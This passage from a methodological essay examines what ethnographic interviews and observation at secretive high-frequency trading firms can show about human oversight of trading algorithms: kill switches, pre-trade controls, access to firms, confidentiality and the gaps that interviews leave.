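# What ethnographies of secretive trading firms can and cannot show about human oversight

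## Trading algorithms, the people around them and the claims at stake

Algorithmic trading is trading in which software decides on and sends orders without a person approving each one. Until the mid-1990s almost every purchase or sale of shares in the United States needed people, usually on the telephone or on a crowded trading floor. MacKenzie (2018), in *Material Signals*, a sociological history that draws on interviews with market participants, describes what replaced them: five large data centres in New Jersey, almost empty of people, where a million messages a second is routine. In the European Union, professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). (ESMA is the European Securities and Markets Authority, which works to align how national regulators supervise.)

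The fastest part of the business is high-frequency trading (HFT), which is fully automated and consists of many small trades. Most observers estimate that it makes up around half of US share trading. Outsiders cannot be much more exact, because public data do not show whether a person or an algorithm placed a given order. HFT firms are mostly small, young and specialised, and they guard their methods closely. They are typically proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money and have no outside clients to report to.

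For about two decades, sociologists and anthropologists have tried to find out what people do in and around secretive trading firms. Their studies now serve as evidence about human oversight, a loose term for any arrangement by which people approve, watch, adjust or stop an automated system. How strong that evidence is depends on how the researchers learned what they report and on the conclusion it is used to support.

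### One order, from idea to exchange

A former high-frequency trader gave MacKenzie an example. The ES, a contract traded in Chicago, and SPY, a share traded in New Jersey, both follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. If the price of the ES jumps by four steps, the price of SPY will almost certainly rise too, and anyone quick enough can buy SPY from sellers who have not yet raised their prices.

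Long before the jump, people at the firm have to spot the pattern, turn it into code and test the code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016, which the industry calls RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise every new or substantially changed algorithm. The firm must also set limits in advance on how many different instruments the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the number of venues it may use. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority looked at how ten proprietary firms handle this stage. Firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, and the better ones began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

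Then the ES jumps. News of the jump travels roughly 1,200 kilometres by microwave link in about four thousandths of a second, close to the limit set by the speed of light. The algorithm runs on a server in the same building as the exchange's computers. A trader told MacKenzie in 2016 that it had to respond to the simpler kinds of signal in less than a millionth of a second; five years earlier, the same trader had thought five millionths adequate. The algorithm produces an order to buy SPY at the old price.

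Before it leaves the firm, the order has to pass the pre-trade risk controls, automatic checks such as price and size limits. The European Commission rules call for price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, as well as ceilings on the value and volume of an order and a cap on the number of messages a firm may send. Another control disables the system after a strategy has been used a preset number of times, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. At many of the firms in the FCA review, these checks run on an internal server, so an order that fails one cannot leave the firm.

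An order that passes goes to the exchange's matching engine. This software maintains the order book, an electronic file of all open bids and offers. If a seller's old offer is still there, the trade happens at once. If the seller's algorithm has already withdrawn it, the new order joins the book as a bid that others can accept.

This is the first point at which a person has anything to look at. RTS 6 requires the trader in charge of the algorithm, or risk staff who do not answer to that trader, to monitor trading in real time for as long as the firm is sending orders. The monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of the event. If something is badly wrong, staff can use a kill switch, which cancels the firm's outstanding orders and stops its algorithms from trading. In the EU text, "kill functionality" covers cancelling orders, while a separate article on business continuity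 covers shutting down the algorithms.

### Approving, supervising, configuring

All this is very different from a trader looking at a price, deciding and picking up the telephone. It also differs, though less, from the stage in between, electronic "hand" trading, in which people executed orders by clicking a mouse. In both, a person approved every order before it reached the market.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made pre-trade controls compulsory, explains why catching errors after orders are sent cannot work at current speeds. In its example, an algorithm malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the problem for two minutes, the algorithm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In the five seconds that the EU allows for an alert, it would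 send 5,000 orders worth $30 million before anyone had read the alert. The example is invented, and the loss would probably be far smaller than the $720 million value of the orders, but the argument for checking orders before they are sent is still hard to rebut. The rule also ended "naked" access, under which some brokers had let customers send unfiltered orders to an exchange in the broker's name.

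A person can have one of three roles in relation to a trading algorithm. Someone who approves must agree to an order before it goes out. Someone who supervises watches orders that go out without prior approval and steps in if necessary. Someone who configures makes decisions in advance by designing the algorithm and setting its limits. Automation has moved most people in trading from the first role to the other two.

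A person still approves individual orders, but only the unusual ones that an automatic check has picked out. ESMA separates hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override on their own, from soft blocks, which warn a trader that an order is nearing a limit. The trader can dismiss a soft block, preferably by a deliberate act such as retyping the order. In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, commends firms that make staff record why they released an order after a soft block and then have a supervisor review the reasons.

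At some firms, a trader has to authorise orders, singly or in batches, before they go to the exchange. ESMA expects some of these firms to argue that they are therefore not engaged in algorithmic trading. It rejects this argument because it considers trading algorithmic if a computer chose the price, quantity or timing. The EU's legal category is wider than the ordinary sense of the term, since it includes traders who formally approve every order while a machine determines most of its details.

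Configuring continues after the algorithm goes live. FINRA's list of faults includes firms that lack adequate procedures for changing credit and capital limits during the trading day, such as requiring prior approval, and for restoring limits after temporary changes. A manager who raises a limit at eleven in the morning so that a profitable strategy can keep running is configuring the system while supervising it. The statement that a firm "has human oversight" therefore conveys very little. A firm can have excellent limits without competent supervision, or the reverse, so evidence that traders watch their screens attentively does not show that anybody set the limits sensibly.

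### Why researchers go and ask

Very little of this is visible from outside. Regulations state what firms must do. Exchange data record orders, prices and times, but they do not show that a manager raised the limit, or that a trader saw an alert and dismissed it. When Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016) surveyed the field in *Cultures of High-frequency Trading*, financial economists working with exchange data had produced most of the research on HFT. Lange and colleagues concluded that the subject probably needs fieldwork among the people concerned.

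The fieldwork they had in mind is ethnography, in which researchers study people in their own setting by being there over time and talking with them. Anthropologists developed it by living in the communities they studied, often for a year or more. Few trading firms would allow that, so in practice researchers have relied on two narrower techniques.

One technique is the semi-structured interview, which follows prepared themes but leaves room for follow-up questions. MacKenzie's interviews with high-frequency traders were less structured than this because commercial confidentiality ruled out a fixed list of questions. He let them talk and gently pressed for detail, with what he calls widely varying success. The other technique is observation, which means watching people at work and recording what they do and say, whether or not the researcher takes part.

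Interviews and observation produce different evidence. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argue that what people say is often a poor predictor of what they do, and they call inferring behaviour from verbal accounts the attitudinal fallacy. A head of risk may sincerely say in an interview that the firm would halt an algorithm at the first sign of trouble, then wait ten minutes on the day because halting is expensive and the trouble may pass. An observer would see that delay only if they were in the room that day, which is unlikely for rare events. Interviews, however, can reach an incident from five years ago or the reasoning behind a limit that nobody has changed since, which a visitor cannot see by watching a quiet trading room.

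Some authors call a study an ethnography even if it consists only of interviews, which blurs the difference between observing something and hearing about it. *The Ethnographic Interview*, a guide for health researchers, repeats a textbook's warning against this. A reader who sees the label on a study of a trading firm may assume that the researcher watched someone use the kill switch, when the researcher was only told about it.

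### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a researcher learns that a firm stops trading whenever it can't track its orders, for example because the exchange's confirmations have stopped arriving. That fact can lead to quite different conclusions.

The most modest claim is that some firms stop trading when they lose track of their orders. One well-documented firm is enough to establish this. An employee's description of the policy in an interview is good evidence that the firm has it, but showing that anyone has ever followed it requires a record or a witness.

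A claim of mechanism explains how something happens. For example, staff may stop because the firm's software uses those confirmations to work out what the firm owns, and without them every new order might add to a position that nobody can see. A single case can also settle this kind of claim, if the researcher got close enough to trace the steps and rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the broker cutting the connection or the exchange telling everyone to stop. But it settles the claim only for that firm, because another firm may stop for other reasons.

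A single case, however rich, cannot support a claim of prevalence such as "most firms do this". That claim needs evidence from all firms or from a sample drawn in a way that does not favour one sort of firm. MacKenzie points out that there is no list of HFT firms from which to draw such a sample. He began with traders he had found through the trade press or met at industry events, and they led him to others. This is a sensible way to learn how algorithms use market signals, but it cannot reliably show how common a practice is.

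Regulators are better placed to establish how common a practice is, because the firms they supervise can hardly refuse to answer. After a joint exercise with national authorities in 2024, ESMA reported that most investment firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, though their practices often differed and were not always robust. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it reviewed, but this supports a weaker conclusion about firms in general. The ten were a mix of large, medium and small firms, and the FCA does not explain in its review how it chose them. Even a random sample of ten would leave plenty of doubt. If a quarter of all firms lacked adequate controls, about 6% of such samples would include none of those firms.

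"Stopping works" is a claim of effectiveness, so testing it requires comparing what firms lost when they stopped with what they would have lost by carrying on. The answer is not obvious, because a firm that halts halfway through a trade may be left holding shares it meant to sell within the second, and if other traders relied on its quotes, the market gets thinner just when it is under strain. The European Commission rules account for this by requiring that a firm be able to shut down its algorithms without creating disorderly trading.

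In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes. Lange and colleagues report that the fall continued until computer systems briefly paused trading, and that prices then rebounded almost at once. This suggests that such controls can work, but nobody can observe what prices would have done if trading had continued. The pause was also imposed by an exchange, not by one firm's kill switch. The FCA's word "adequate" doesn't settle the question either, because it expresses a supervisor's judgement of the controls, not a count of the errors they caught.

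The last kind of claim is transfer, meaning that a finding from one setting also holds in another. For example, someone might argue that a company that loses track of its AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human input) should halt them because trading firms halt their algorithms. More evidence about trading cannot establish this by itself. Someone also has to study the second setting, or show that whatever made the practice work in trading is present there.

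People understandably draw such conclusions, because trading is an early and very large case of automatic checks replacing human approval, with regulation and a record of accidents to study. Lange and colleagues proposed HFT in 2016 as an exemplary case for studying algorithms elsewhere in society. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic" and raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails for trading by AI agents, analogous to circuit breakers (automatic pauses in trading) and kill switches. Adopting that idea means relying on both a claim of effectiveness and a claim of transfer, and fieldwork at one trading firm, however long, cannot settle either claim.

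## Why trading firms keep researchers out, and on what terms they let them in

Fieldwork at even one trading firm is hard to arrange, chiefly because a trading strategy can be explained in a few words. The pattern in the ES and SPY example takes two sentences to explain, and a competitor who hears them can start copying it the same day. The industry has long known about that pattern, which is presumably why a former trader was willing to describe it to MacKenzie. A new pattern loses value with each firm that learns of it, because only the first order to arrive gets the old price.

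Code takes longer to write than a strategy takes to explain, but a departing employee can copy it in minutes, and a rival who has it saves a great deal of testing. US law gives firms another reason for caution, because it protects information as a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. If a firm let an academic observe its work without a signed agreement, a defence lawyer might cite that years later as evidence that the firm had not taken such measures.

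The fear of theft has some basis. In January 2025, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against a former employee of Headlands Technologies, a quantitative trading firm, for stealing and attempting to steal its trade secrets. *Extra* (Lee 2026), a post in a court-reporting newsletter, followed the case through its hearings. Prosecutors seized 15 terabytes of files from the defendant's new firm. An FBI expert compared the new firm's code with Headlands' code, likened them to two textbooks that match sentence by sentence, and concluded that one derived from the other. Headlands had picked the files for the comparison, and the expert admitted under cross-examination to having no education in trading. The key question for the judge was whether the code was unique or twenty or so other firms used it too.

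The trial was due to begin on 14 September 2026. The judge moved it to November to allow more time for a dispute over a defence witness, according to Law360's *Quantitative Trader's Trade Secret Trial Pushed To November*. On 5 November the defendant denied the charges before a jury and argued that he had not used a secret recipe at his new venture, as Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial* reports.

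Even the court had trouble discussing the code in public. Prosecutors asked the judge to close the courtroom for parts of the trial and of the expert hearings. The defence and Lee objected, and the judge ordered a limited closure. When the private screens failed during one hearing, a prosecutor asked that people in the public gallery move to the jury box, where they could not see the code. A sociologist who asks for a desk in a trading room is asking to sit much closer to the same sort of screen.

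Civil disputes can also drag on. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, won a $6 million judgment in its dispute with Portofino Technologies, a Swiss cryptocurrency trading firm, but dropped its trade secrets lawsuit in July 2026. According to Law360's *Portofino Says Citadel Used Dismissal To Fuel Press Campaign*, Portofino calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" and accuses Citadel of using the dismissal to stir up bad press.

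Neither case involves a researcher, and a visitor taking notes could not copy 15 terabytes of data. But the cases show that firms will spend years in court over code, so it is unsurprising that they turn away strangers. Not everything a firm guards is necessarily valuable, though. If twenty firms really do use similar code, each is protecting something the other nineteen already have. An outsider has no good way to tell whether a firm's competitors already have what it is protecting, and the firm itself may not know.

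Firms have also had to consider their reputation since March 2014, when the journalist Michael Lewis published *Flash Boys*, a bestseller that portrayed high-frequency traders as rigging the US share market. As far as a firm knows, a stranger who asks how it makes its money might be researching a similar book. Bad publicity could also make firms more open, since a firm that thinks the press has maligned it may want an academic to see how it really works. That would improve access but weaken the evidence, because the firms most confident of making a good impression would be the ones to open up.

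### Studying up

Anthropologists ran into this problem long before trading became electronic. Around 1970, Laura Nader urged her colleagues to study powerful institutions in their own societies as well as people at the margins, which she called "studying up". According to *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping* (1998), she expected problems with both access and method. A company may be able to turn an anthropologist away more easily than a poor village can, because it has a receptionist, a policy on outside research and lawyers.

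Hugh Gusterson met an extreme version of this when he studied nuclear weapons scientists at Livermore in California. The laboratory had 8,000 employees, and national security law forbade him to observe any of them at work. In 1997 he suggested that anthropologists who study up may have to abandon or rely less on participant observation, in which the researcher shares people's daily life while recording it. He proposed "polymorphous engagement" instead, which means research across several sites, some of them virtual. The advice was sensible, but following it leaves researchers fewer chances to check what people say about human oversight against what they do.

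In *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied*, Souleles (2018) describes how he first sought access to private equity firms the traditional way, by asking for it. These firms buy whole companies with other people's money and a lot of debt, and he wanted to know why their investors buy, manage and sell as they do. He phoned or emailed a hundred firms in New York. Most never answered. Some said they had a policy against research, or that they were winding down a fund and he would find it dull. His most promising contact, an executive and former journalist, asked for an email explaining the project. Souleles proposed to begin with interviews and move on to watching people work. He promised confidentiality, asked for no money and offered to share his findings, but the firm declined.

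He had approached the firms through their websites and secretaries, as their rules for strangers required, but he came to see these channels as a way to divert outsiders. Anthropologists like to respect the customs of the people they study, but doing so here would have meant accepting that the firms keep anthropologists out.

A company whose algorithms trade in public markets has a fairly weak claim to be left alone by scholars, whatever its claim to protect its code. But its engineers need protection, because they can lose their jobs for describing how the company sets its limits. Souleles seems right both to have stopped waiting for firms to invite him in and to have kept hiding the identities of the people who talked to him.

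### Getting in, or near enough

Souleles finally found people to interview by attending a one-day industry conference. The advertised price was about $400, but he said he couldn't afford it and got in for about $200. He had taken the idea from Gillian Tett, a *Financial Times* journalist and trained anthropologist, who compared finance conferences to the Tajik marriage rituals of her graduate research because both bring a scattered group together. He collected a dozen business cards, and five of the people who gave them to him agreed to talk. Their referrals and a second event brought the number to fourteen. By September 2014, after a little over two years, he had done 103 interviews with 83 people in finance and attended sixteen conferences and other events.

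Even a friendly contact did not guarantee a meeting. Souleles prints his correspondence with a venture capital partner's assistant, which began in January 2014, was still going in mid-May, and led to one of his best interviews. A researcher with less time would have given up and interviewed someone less busy, and readers could not have known this from the results.

Conferences probably give researchers better access to private equity than to high-frequency trading, because private equity managers need to meet potential investors. A proprietary trading firm has no investors to attract, but it still has to hire engineers, rent network links and deal with exchanges. The people it deals with are easier to reach. *Metadata for a Material Sociology of High-Frequency Trading, 2018-2022* (MacKenzie, 2023) describes a project whose team interviewed exchange staff, regulators and suppliers of software,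 hardware and communications, as well as traders. The team also attended industry meetings and training courses and used documents, many of which are available without a trading firm's help. A supplier who has installed equipment at many firms can make comparisons that few traders can, but does not see who raises a limit during the trading day.

Other anthropologists of finance got in through people they knew, and Souleles admits he read their accounts with some envy. Caitlin Zaloom found a job as a runner at the Chicago Board of Trade through a family friend. A close friend of Hirokazu Miyazaki's mother introduced him to the manager of a derivatives unit, and Miyazaki says his project would never have got going without that introduction. Two well-connected women gave Melissa Fisher the names of about twenty women on Wall Street, nearly all of whom agreed to take part.

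That acceptance rate is remarkable given that Souleles was refused a hundred times, but twenty people known to the same two friends probably have a lot in common. An introduction also puts the researcher under an obligation. The manager who lets in a friend's son is a gatekeeper, someone who decides whether a researcher may enter and what the researcher may see, and it is awkward to embarrass a person who has done the family a favour.

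Karen Ho took a non-banking job at an investment bank and later interviewed people she had met there or knew through Princeton. Working at a firm lets a researcher observe ordinary days for longer than any other form of access. But a trading firm's employment contract would probably forbid much of what an ethnographer wants to publish.

Where a researcher gets in also affects the conclusions. Ho described a short-term culture across Wall Street, including private equity. Souleles objects that private equity investors own and manage companies for up to ten years, while investment bankers usually just advise on a sale, so a sample full of bankers could make all of finance look like banking. In a trading firm, a researcher who enters through the risk department may conclude that limits govern what traders do, while one who sits with the traders may conclude that everybody complains about limits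 and gets them raised.

He was never embedded in a private equity office, and says he likely doesn't know what he is missing about how one runs. He was a man in his late twenties from Columbia University, and in a suit he looked like a job applicant. Some interviewees may have thought they were giving career advice. That impression got him appointments but, he suspects, also made people more restrained.

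Former employees can meet a researcher without asking a manager, but their dealings with the firm do not always end when they leave. In November 2026, Hedgeweek's *Point72 quant claims $30m withheld amid AI code theft dispute* reported on a former analyst at Cubist, the hedge fund Point72's quantitative trading division, who accuses the fund of withholding $30m. People in that position have strong reasons to say nothing to a sociologist, and those who do talk may be acting on a grievance.

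### What the terms do to the evidence

A researcher who gets past the gatekeeper still has to agree terms. Dana Fisher, a sociologist who studies political organisations, describes such a negotiation in *doing qualitative research as if counsel is hiding in the closet*, an essay for the magazine Contexts. Before she could study young activists at the largest canvassing organisation in the United States, she had to sign a memorandum that settled what she could see, whom she could meet and what she could ask about.

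The memorandum also committed Fisher to handling her data under her university's ethics rules, which was lucky, because people at the organisation tried several times to get her notes. One offered to hide in a closet and listen to the interviews. Just before her book came out, the organisation's lawyers demanded all her data and threatened to block publication. They had no legal grounds, but Fisher still spent thousands of dollars on a lawyer. A trading firm could afford a longer legal fight, and it owns code that courts will protect.

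When a researcher has signed a confidentiality agreement, readers can't infer anything from what the researcher leaves out. If a book about a trading firm never mentions an algorithm running out of control, it may never have happened, the researcher may have been absent when it did, or the researcher may have seen it but promised not to write about it. The book can still be good evidence that the firm has a kill switch, but it is poor evidence that the kill switch has never failed.

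Some agreements rule out whole topics, and sometimes researchers avoid a topic before the firm asks them to. MacKenzie writes that preparatory work taught his team how deeply they could probe without intruding on "trade secrets". Lange faced restrictions even after getting into trading rooms. Such restrictions hinder the study of oversight less than the study of strategy, since a firm gives little away by revealing who may authorise a new algorithm. The exact limits on trading are more sensitive. A rival could learn from a position limit how large the firm's bets can get, and a rival who knew exactly what makes the firm stop trading might try to trigger it. A study may therefore report that limits exist and who can change them, but leave out how tight they are, which a reader would need to know to judge whether they could prevent a serious loss.

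Anonymity encourages people to talk. Fisher began promising confidentiality to everyone after a congressional committee employee, who had agreed to be named, found a draft online that quoted him and sent her an aggressive email. He calmed down when she sent him the transcript containing his consent, but she took him out of her book anyway. She finds that confidentiality tends to produce more interesting data.

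Anonymity makes the results harder to check or combine. If a study calls its subject "a firm in Chicago", nobody can look for that firm in court files or records of regulators' penalties. Two articles about "a firm in Chicago" may describe the same firm, so a reader who treats them as independent confirmation may be counting the same risk manager twice. Not every firm insists on anonymity, and Tyler Capital waived it.

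Review before publication can improve a text, because an engineer who reads a draft will catch mistakes about complicated trading systems that a sociologist would not. Fisher asks interviewees for approval before she quotes them directly, which also lets them withdraw a quotation. Souleles offered his private equity firm only a report or presentation of his findings, with no mention of a veto. If a firm did have a say over the text, the embarrassing passages that survived deserve more trust than the flattering ones.

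### Taking the researcher's word

Many funders and journals now want researchers to deposit their data so that others can use and check them. MacKenzie's project, which ran from 2018 to 2022 with money from Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, has an entry at the UK Data Service, an archive for that purpose. The entry contains only a description, because the team had guaranteed interviewees that nobody outside it would see the transcripts or notes. The description lists the kinds of people the team interviewed, but not how many there were, when the interviews took place or what the questions were, although publishing those details would be unlikely to expose anyone.

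Sociologists who want more openness argue that ethnographers invite suspicion when they disguise people and places and lock away or destroy their notes. If ethnographers named the place, others could go back to it or at least look it up. With access to the notes, they could also check whether a quotation keeps its meaning in context and whether the author left out interviewees who disagreed.

Courts are much less trusting. According to Lee, a finance professor who was the defence's expert at the Headlands hearings ran into problems with his non-disclosure agreements. The judge wanted to know which code he claimed to have seen in a textbook, and which textbook it was. The judge would not allow his testimony unless the defence went through the code file by file. An ethnographer who writes that "several firms" override their soft blocks usually faces no such questions, and could not answer them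 all under a promise like MacKenzie's.

The usual reply is that without confidentiality there would be nothing to check. Fisher's experience supports this. She had to keep her notes from someone in the organisation she was studying, rather than from a rival or a journalist. Anyone can read a public archive, including the head of trading, who would easily recognise which of thirty colleagues said that the morning checks were a formality. Removing the names would not help much in a firm that small.

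The reply is too strong as a general rule, though. Souleles promised confidentiality and the firm still turned him down, so the promise is not enough to get a researcher in, and Tyler Capital's waiver shows that it is not always necessary. MacKenzie's interviewees included regulators and exchange staff, some of whom might have let others read their transcripts if the team had asked them individually.

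Open transcripts would also solve only part of the problem. Another researcher could use them to check whether MacKenzie had reported his interviewees fairly, but not to find out whether the interviewees had told him the truth or what the people who refused to meet him would have said. For claims about how common a practice is, those gaps matter more than any doubt about MacKenzie's honesty.

Delaying the release of interviews may be a compromise, because trading secrets lose their value over time. A response time that seemed adequate in 2011 was too slow by 2016, and a rival would gain little today from a description of the older system. Researchers could ask new interviewees to agree to release after, say, fifteen years, with a longer wait for anyone still working in the industry. For interviews they already have, they would need to go back to each person for permission.

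## What interviews with traders and engineers reveal and what they miss

Most of what sociologists know about the people who run trading algorithms comes from interviews, since a firm that won't let a researcher observe its work may still let an employee be interviewed. For his 2018 article on the signals that algorithms respond to, MacKenzie interviewed 194 market participants, 54 of them high-frequency traders. His 2021 book, *Trading at the Speed of Light*, draws on 337 interviews, according to Duterme's *Be their guest, not their confidant*, which criticizes how heavily scholars of finance depend on interviews. Interviewees have told researchers a good deal about what people do once the algorithms are running, but it is harder to know what they left out.

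### What interviewees said about the human role

The most direct answers, which are also the oldest, come from fourteen interviews that Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra (2012) report in *Structured interviews of computer-based traders*. They carried out the interviews in late 2011 for a British government project on the future of computer trading. Each interview lasted between 46 minutes and two and a half hours. Eleven of the fourteen people were senior managers, six of them at funds that trade by computer. Only one interviewee, a programmer, is listed as working for a "proprietary trading firm".

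A manager at an electronic market maker, a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell, said the firm calls its traders "anti-traders". They mainly supervise systems that run by themselves on an ordinary day. If the market behaves oddly or a connection fails, the trader winds down the firm's position while colleagues work out what has happened. A manager at a hedge fund described a different job, in which traders configure the algorithm by constantly adjusting the weight it gives to each piece of data.

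According to the study's summary, when the market no longer fits the model, "the algorithm is stopped". In the interviews, a trader stops it at the market maker, but a manager at a small quantitative fund described an automatic process. He explained that after a price move of 2 or 3%, the model rates its forecasts as less reliable and sells its holdings. He also said that when market data arrive late, "you have to shut that down", where "you" could mean a person or a program. Only some of the interviews therefore support citing the summary as evidence that people stop algorithms.

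The market maker also keeps secrets from its own staff. Each researcher knows the signals he or she worked on, and only one or two people can see how all the signals fit together. This protects the firm when an employee leaves, but it means the trader on duty may not know what the algorithm is supposed to be doing.

Later studies deal mostly with machine learning, in which a system derives rules from data instead of following rules that people wrote. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) uses 182 interviews from a project at Copenhagen Business School, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to investment, trading or risk. A developer at a large British hedge fund told the project that the best model the team had ever had did well over ten years of backtests (trials on past market data), but that senior managers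 refused to let it trade because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. In this case, oversight meant approving or rejecting a model before there was any trading to watch.

Hansen and Borch also describe supervision from outside the trading firm. A clearing bank settles its clients' trades and lends them money to trade with, so it stands to lose money if a client's algorithm goes wrong. The head of a risk team at one such bank had commissioned a model to detect unusual activity, such as ten thousand trades in a second from a client who normally makes one. He said he would then phone the client and ask whether everything was all right.

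Borch (2022), in *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, drew on 213 interviews to compare rules written by people with rules learned by machines. He found that with some forms of machine learning, firms lack insight into how and why the system produces its rules. Human-written algorithms also present difficulties. In *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, a popular essay published by ScienceNordic the same year, Borch writes that managers have trouble keeping track of which algorithms their traders are developing, and that a firm's algorithms can end up trading with each other, which may be illegal. His book *Trading Beyond Understanding*, which the University of Copenhagen announced in June 2026, draws on more than a decade of fieldwork and over 200 interviews. In it he describes the machine-learning systems, which he calls "trading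 automatons", as opaque even to their designers.

Hansen (2025), in *The Stack Inversion*, turned to the way developers, data scientists and engineers talk about building and operating trading systems, again with 182 interviews. He argues that scholars concentrate too much on the algorithm and neglect the other layers of the computer system on which it depends. If he is right, a question such as "who watches the algorithm?" is too narrow, because the fault may lie in a layer that someone else looks after, or that nobody does. (The Copenhagen studies share much of their fieldwork, so their totals should not be added together.)

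The newest study, Svetlova and Arnoldi's *The end of theory?* (2026), covers finance more broadly. It draws on 22 interviews with people in investment, commercial banking, credit, central banking and financial analysis, and on 75 hours at industry conferences and exhibitions. Some participants refused to be recorded, so the researchers took notes. Interviewees described professionals who override a model's output when they judge it unreliable. But a developer of an AI trading product gave reason to doubt how often this happens, remarking somewhat sarcastically that if such products complied with regulations, traders would use this as an excuse to rely heavily on the output. Time at conferences also can't substitute for time in a trading room, because people at a conference are presenting their work to strangers.

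### What an hour of talk can reach

Some of this material was available only through interviews. MacKenzie wanted to know how US share trading came to produce the signals that algorithms now use, so he had to study conflicts that began in the 1970s. It was too late to observe them, but he could read documents and interview people who had been there.

Interviewing the same person again can also bring out details he first withheld. In October 2011 a trader hinted to MacKenzie that some firms knew what was trading on the Chicago futures exchange before the exchange told everyone. He would not say how, adding that he might lose his legs as well as his job if he did. In a later interview he said that a senior colleague had given him this warning in complete seriousness. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the practice in 2013, the trader confirmed it. The exchange often sent a firm confirmation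 that its own order had been executed a fraction of a second before the trade appeared in the general data feed.

Interviews also provide accounts of rare events such as the flash crash of 2010. A hedge fund manager told Beunza and colleagues that he learned of it because a couple of traders shouted, "What is going on?" He said that without any news to explain the fall, he would normally have dismissed it as a typing error and assumed that prices would bounce back. His account is useful evidence of how a competent person might misread an emergency, but he gave it about a year and a half later, when he knew how the crash had ended.

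Interviewees can also give reasons. Someone observing the British hedge fund would have seen only that a promising model never went live, but the developer could explain why. These explanations should be treated with some care, because people often come up with reasons afterwards. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees said that people can take whatever "economic intuition story" they want from a model's results, and another described colleagues who construct explanations for findings that nobody understands. People may well do the same when a sociologist interviews them.

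The last advantage of interviews is that they can cover far more institutions than any observer could visit for long. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) reports 189 interviews at 141 institutions. Trading firms in this fieldwork generally had kill switches and increased the size of a new strategy only gradually. Such agreement makes it very likely that kill switches are widespread among the kind of firm that gives interviews. It is weaker evidence about whether the switches work, and Min and Borch concede that informants may have an interest in presenting their firms as reliable.

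In loosely structured interviews, the number of people who mention a topic is also a poor measure of how many care about it. Of the 45 machine-learning users in Hansen and Borch's study, 12 discussed overfitting, the mistake of treating random noise in past data as a pattern that will continue. The other 33 may also have been concerned about it but talked about other things. Any count of interviewees who mentioned human monitoring has the same limitation.

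### What people will not say

Duterme, who teaches at a Brussels management school and has done fieldwork in a trading room, thinks researchers have come to rely on interviews without asking what interviews miss. He cites a review of 449 articles in financial geography, the study of where finance happens and why. Only ten used participant observation as their main method, and another ten as a secondary one. He argues that interviews leave three gaps, which he calls the inadmissible, the unconscious and the unspeakable, and that more interviews cannot fill them.

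The inadmissible covers whatever people in finance agree not to discuss because it would embarrass all of them. Duterme's best example concerns the rules that Belgium introduced after the subprime crisis, which banned banks from trading on their own account. A bank's traders could no longer bet its money on their own views and could only carry out customers' orders. If Ikea wants to change 40 million euros into Swedish kronor, a salesperson passes on the order, and the trader buys the kronor and sells them to Ikea at a slightly higher price. Most of the traders Duterme met told him, often with nostalgia, that the new rules were a straitjacket. One told him he should have come earlier. The trader admitted that there had been abuses, but said the regulators had gone much too far and traders now only executed client orders.

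Then Duterme spent an afternoon at the desk of an experienced currency trader. He noticed that the trader was placing many buy orders although no salesperson had asked for anything, and he asked which customer they were for. The trader said that there was no customer, but that the currency was cheap and you had to take advantage of that. When Duterme asked whether he was allowed to do this, the trader said it was all right within certain limits. He added that when central bank inspectors asked questions, the traders always found something to say, for instance that they were anticipating a customer's request.

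The excuse presumably works because dealers sometimes do buy ahead of orders they expect, and an inspector cannot easily prove what a trader expected last month. The episode shows that a practice interviewees had described as finished was still going on at one desk. It does not show how many traders did the same, or whether this trader had ever claimed otherwise. He was also making his own decisions, not supervising an algorithm, so the episode is evidence about what people in finance admit to but is not direct evidence about automated trading.

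The trader's account casts some doubt on official evidence. The inspectors came to the bank and asked questions, much as a sociologist would, and according to the trader they got a prepared answer. Regulators can compel an answer, but to learn the truth they also need checks such as matching each purchase to a customer's order.

Duterme also needed to ask his question, because watching alone would have left him with a puzzling series of orders and no explanation. On another occasion he pointed to a number on a trader's screen and learned that it was the running profit on which the trader's annual bonus depended, a subject that people in finance rarely raise in interviews. He therefore recommends what he calls ethnographic interviews, in which the researcher talks to people at work about things they can both see. This is a good method for researchers who can get access to the trading desk.

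### What they no longer notice

The second gap arises because people leave out what seems too obvious to mention, not because they are hiding it. When Duterme asked traders and asset managers where they got their information, they named central bank announcements, companies' quarterly reports and US unemployment figures. None of them mentioned the Bloomberg Terminal, the system that delivered all of this to them, already formatted and partly interpreted. Duterme could hardly overlook it after eight hours in the trading room, where its windows filled the screens of traders and salespeople.

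In this case, however, a different question might have been enough. Beunza and colleagues asked people to take them through any event resembling a flash crash, and the hedge fund manager brought up Bloomberg unprompted. He said that when something happens, the first thing his desk normally sees is the chat messages lighting up. People asked to retell an afternoon describe their equipment as well as the sources they would name if asked directly. Duterme is too pessimistic when he says that further interviews cannot solve the problem, though the interviewer has to guess which routines to ask about.

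The routines that matter for oversight are probably dull. A trader who has dismissed the same warning every morning for three years may not think of it as dismissing a warning, and so may honestly tell a researcher that staff "hardly ever" override the controls.

### What they cannot put into words

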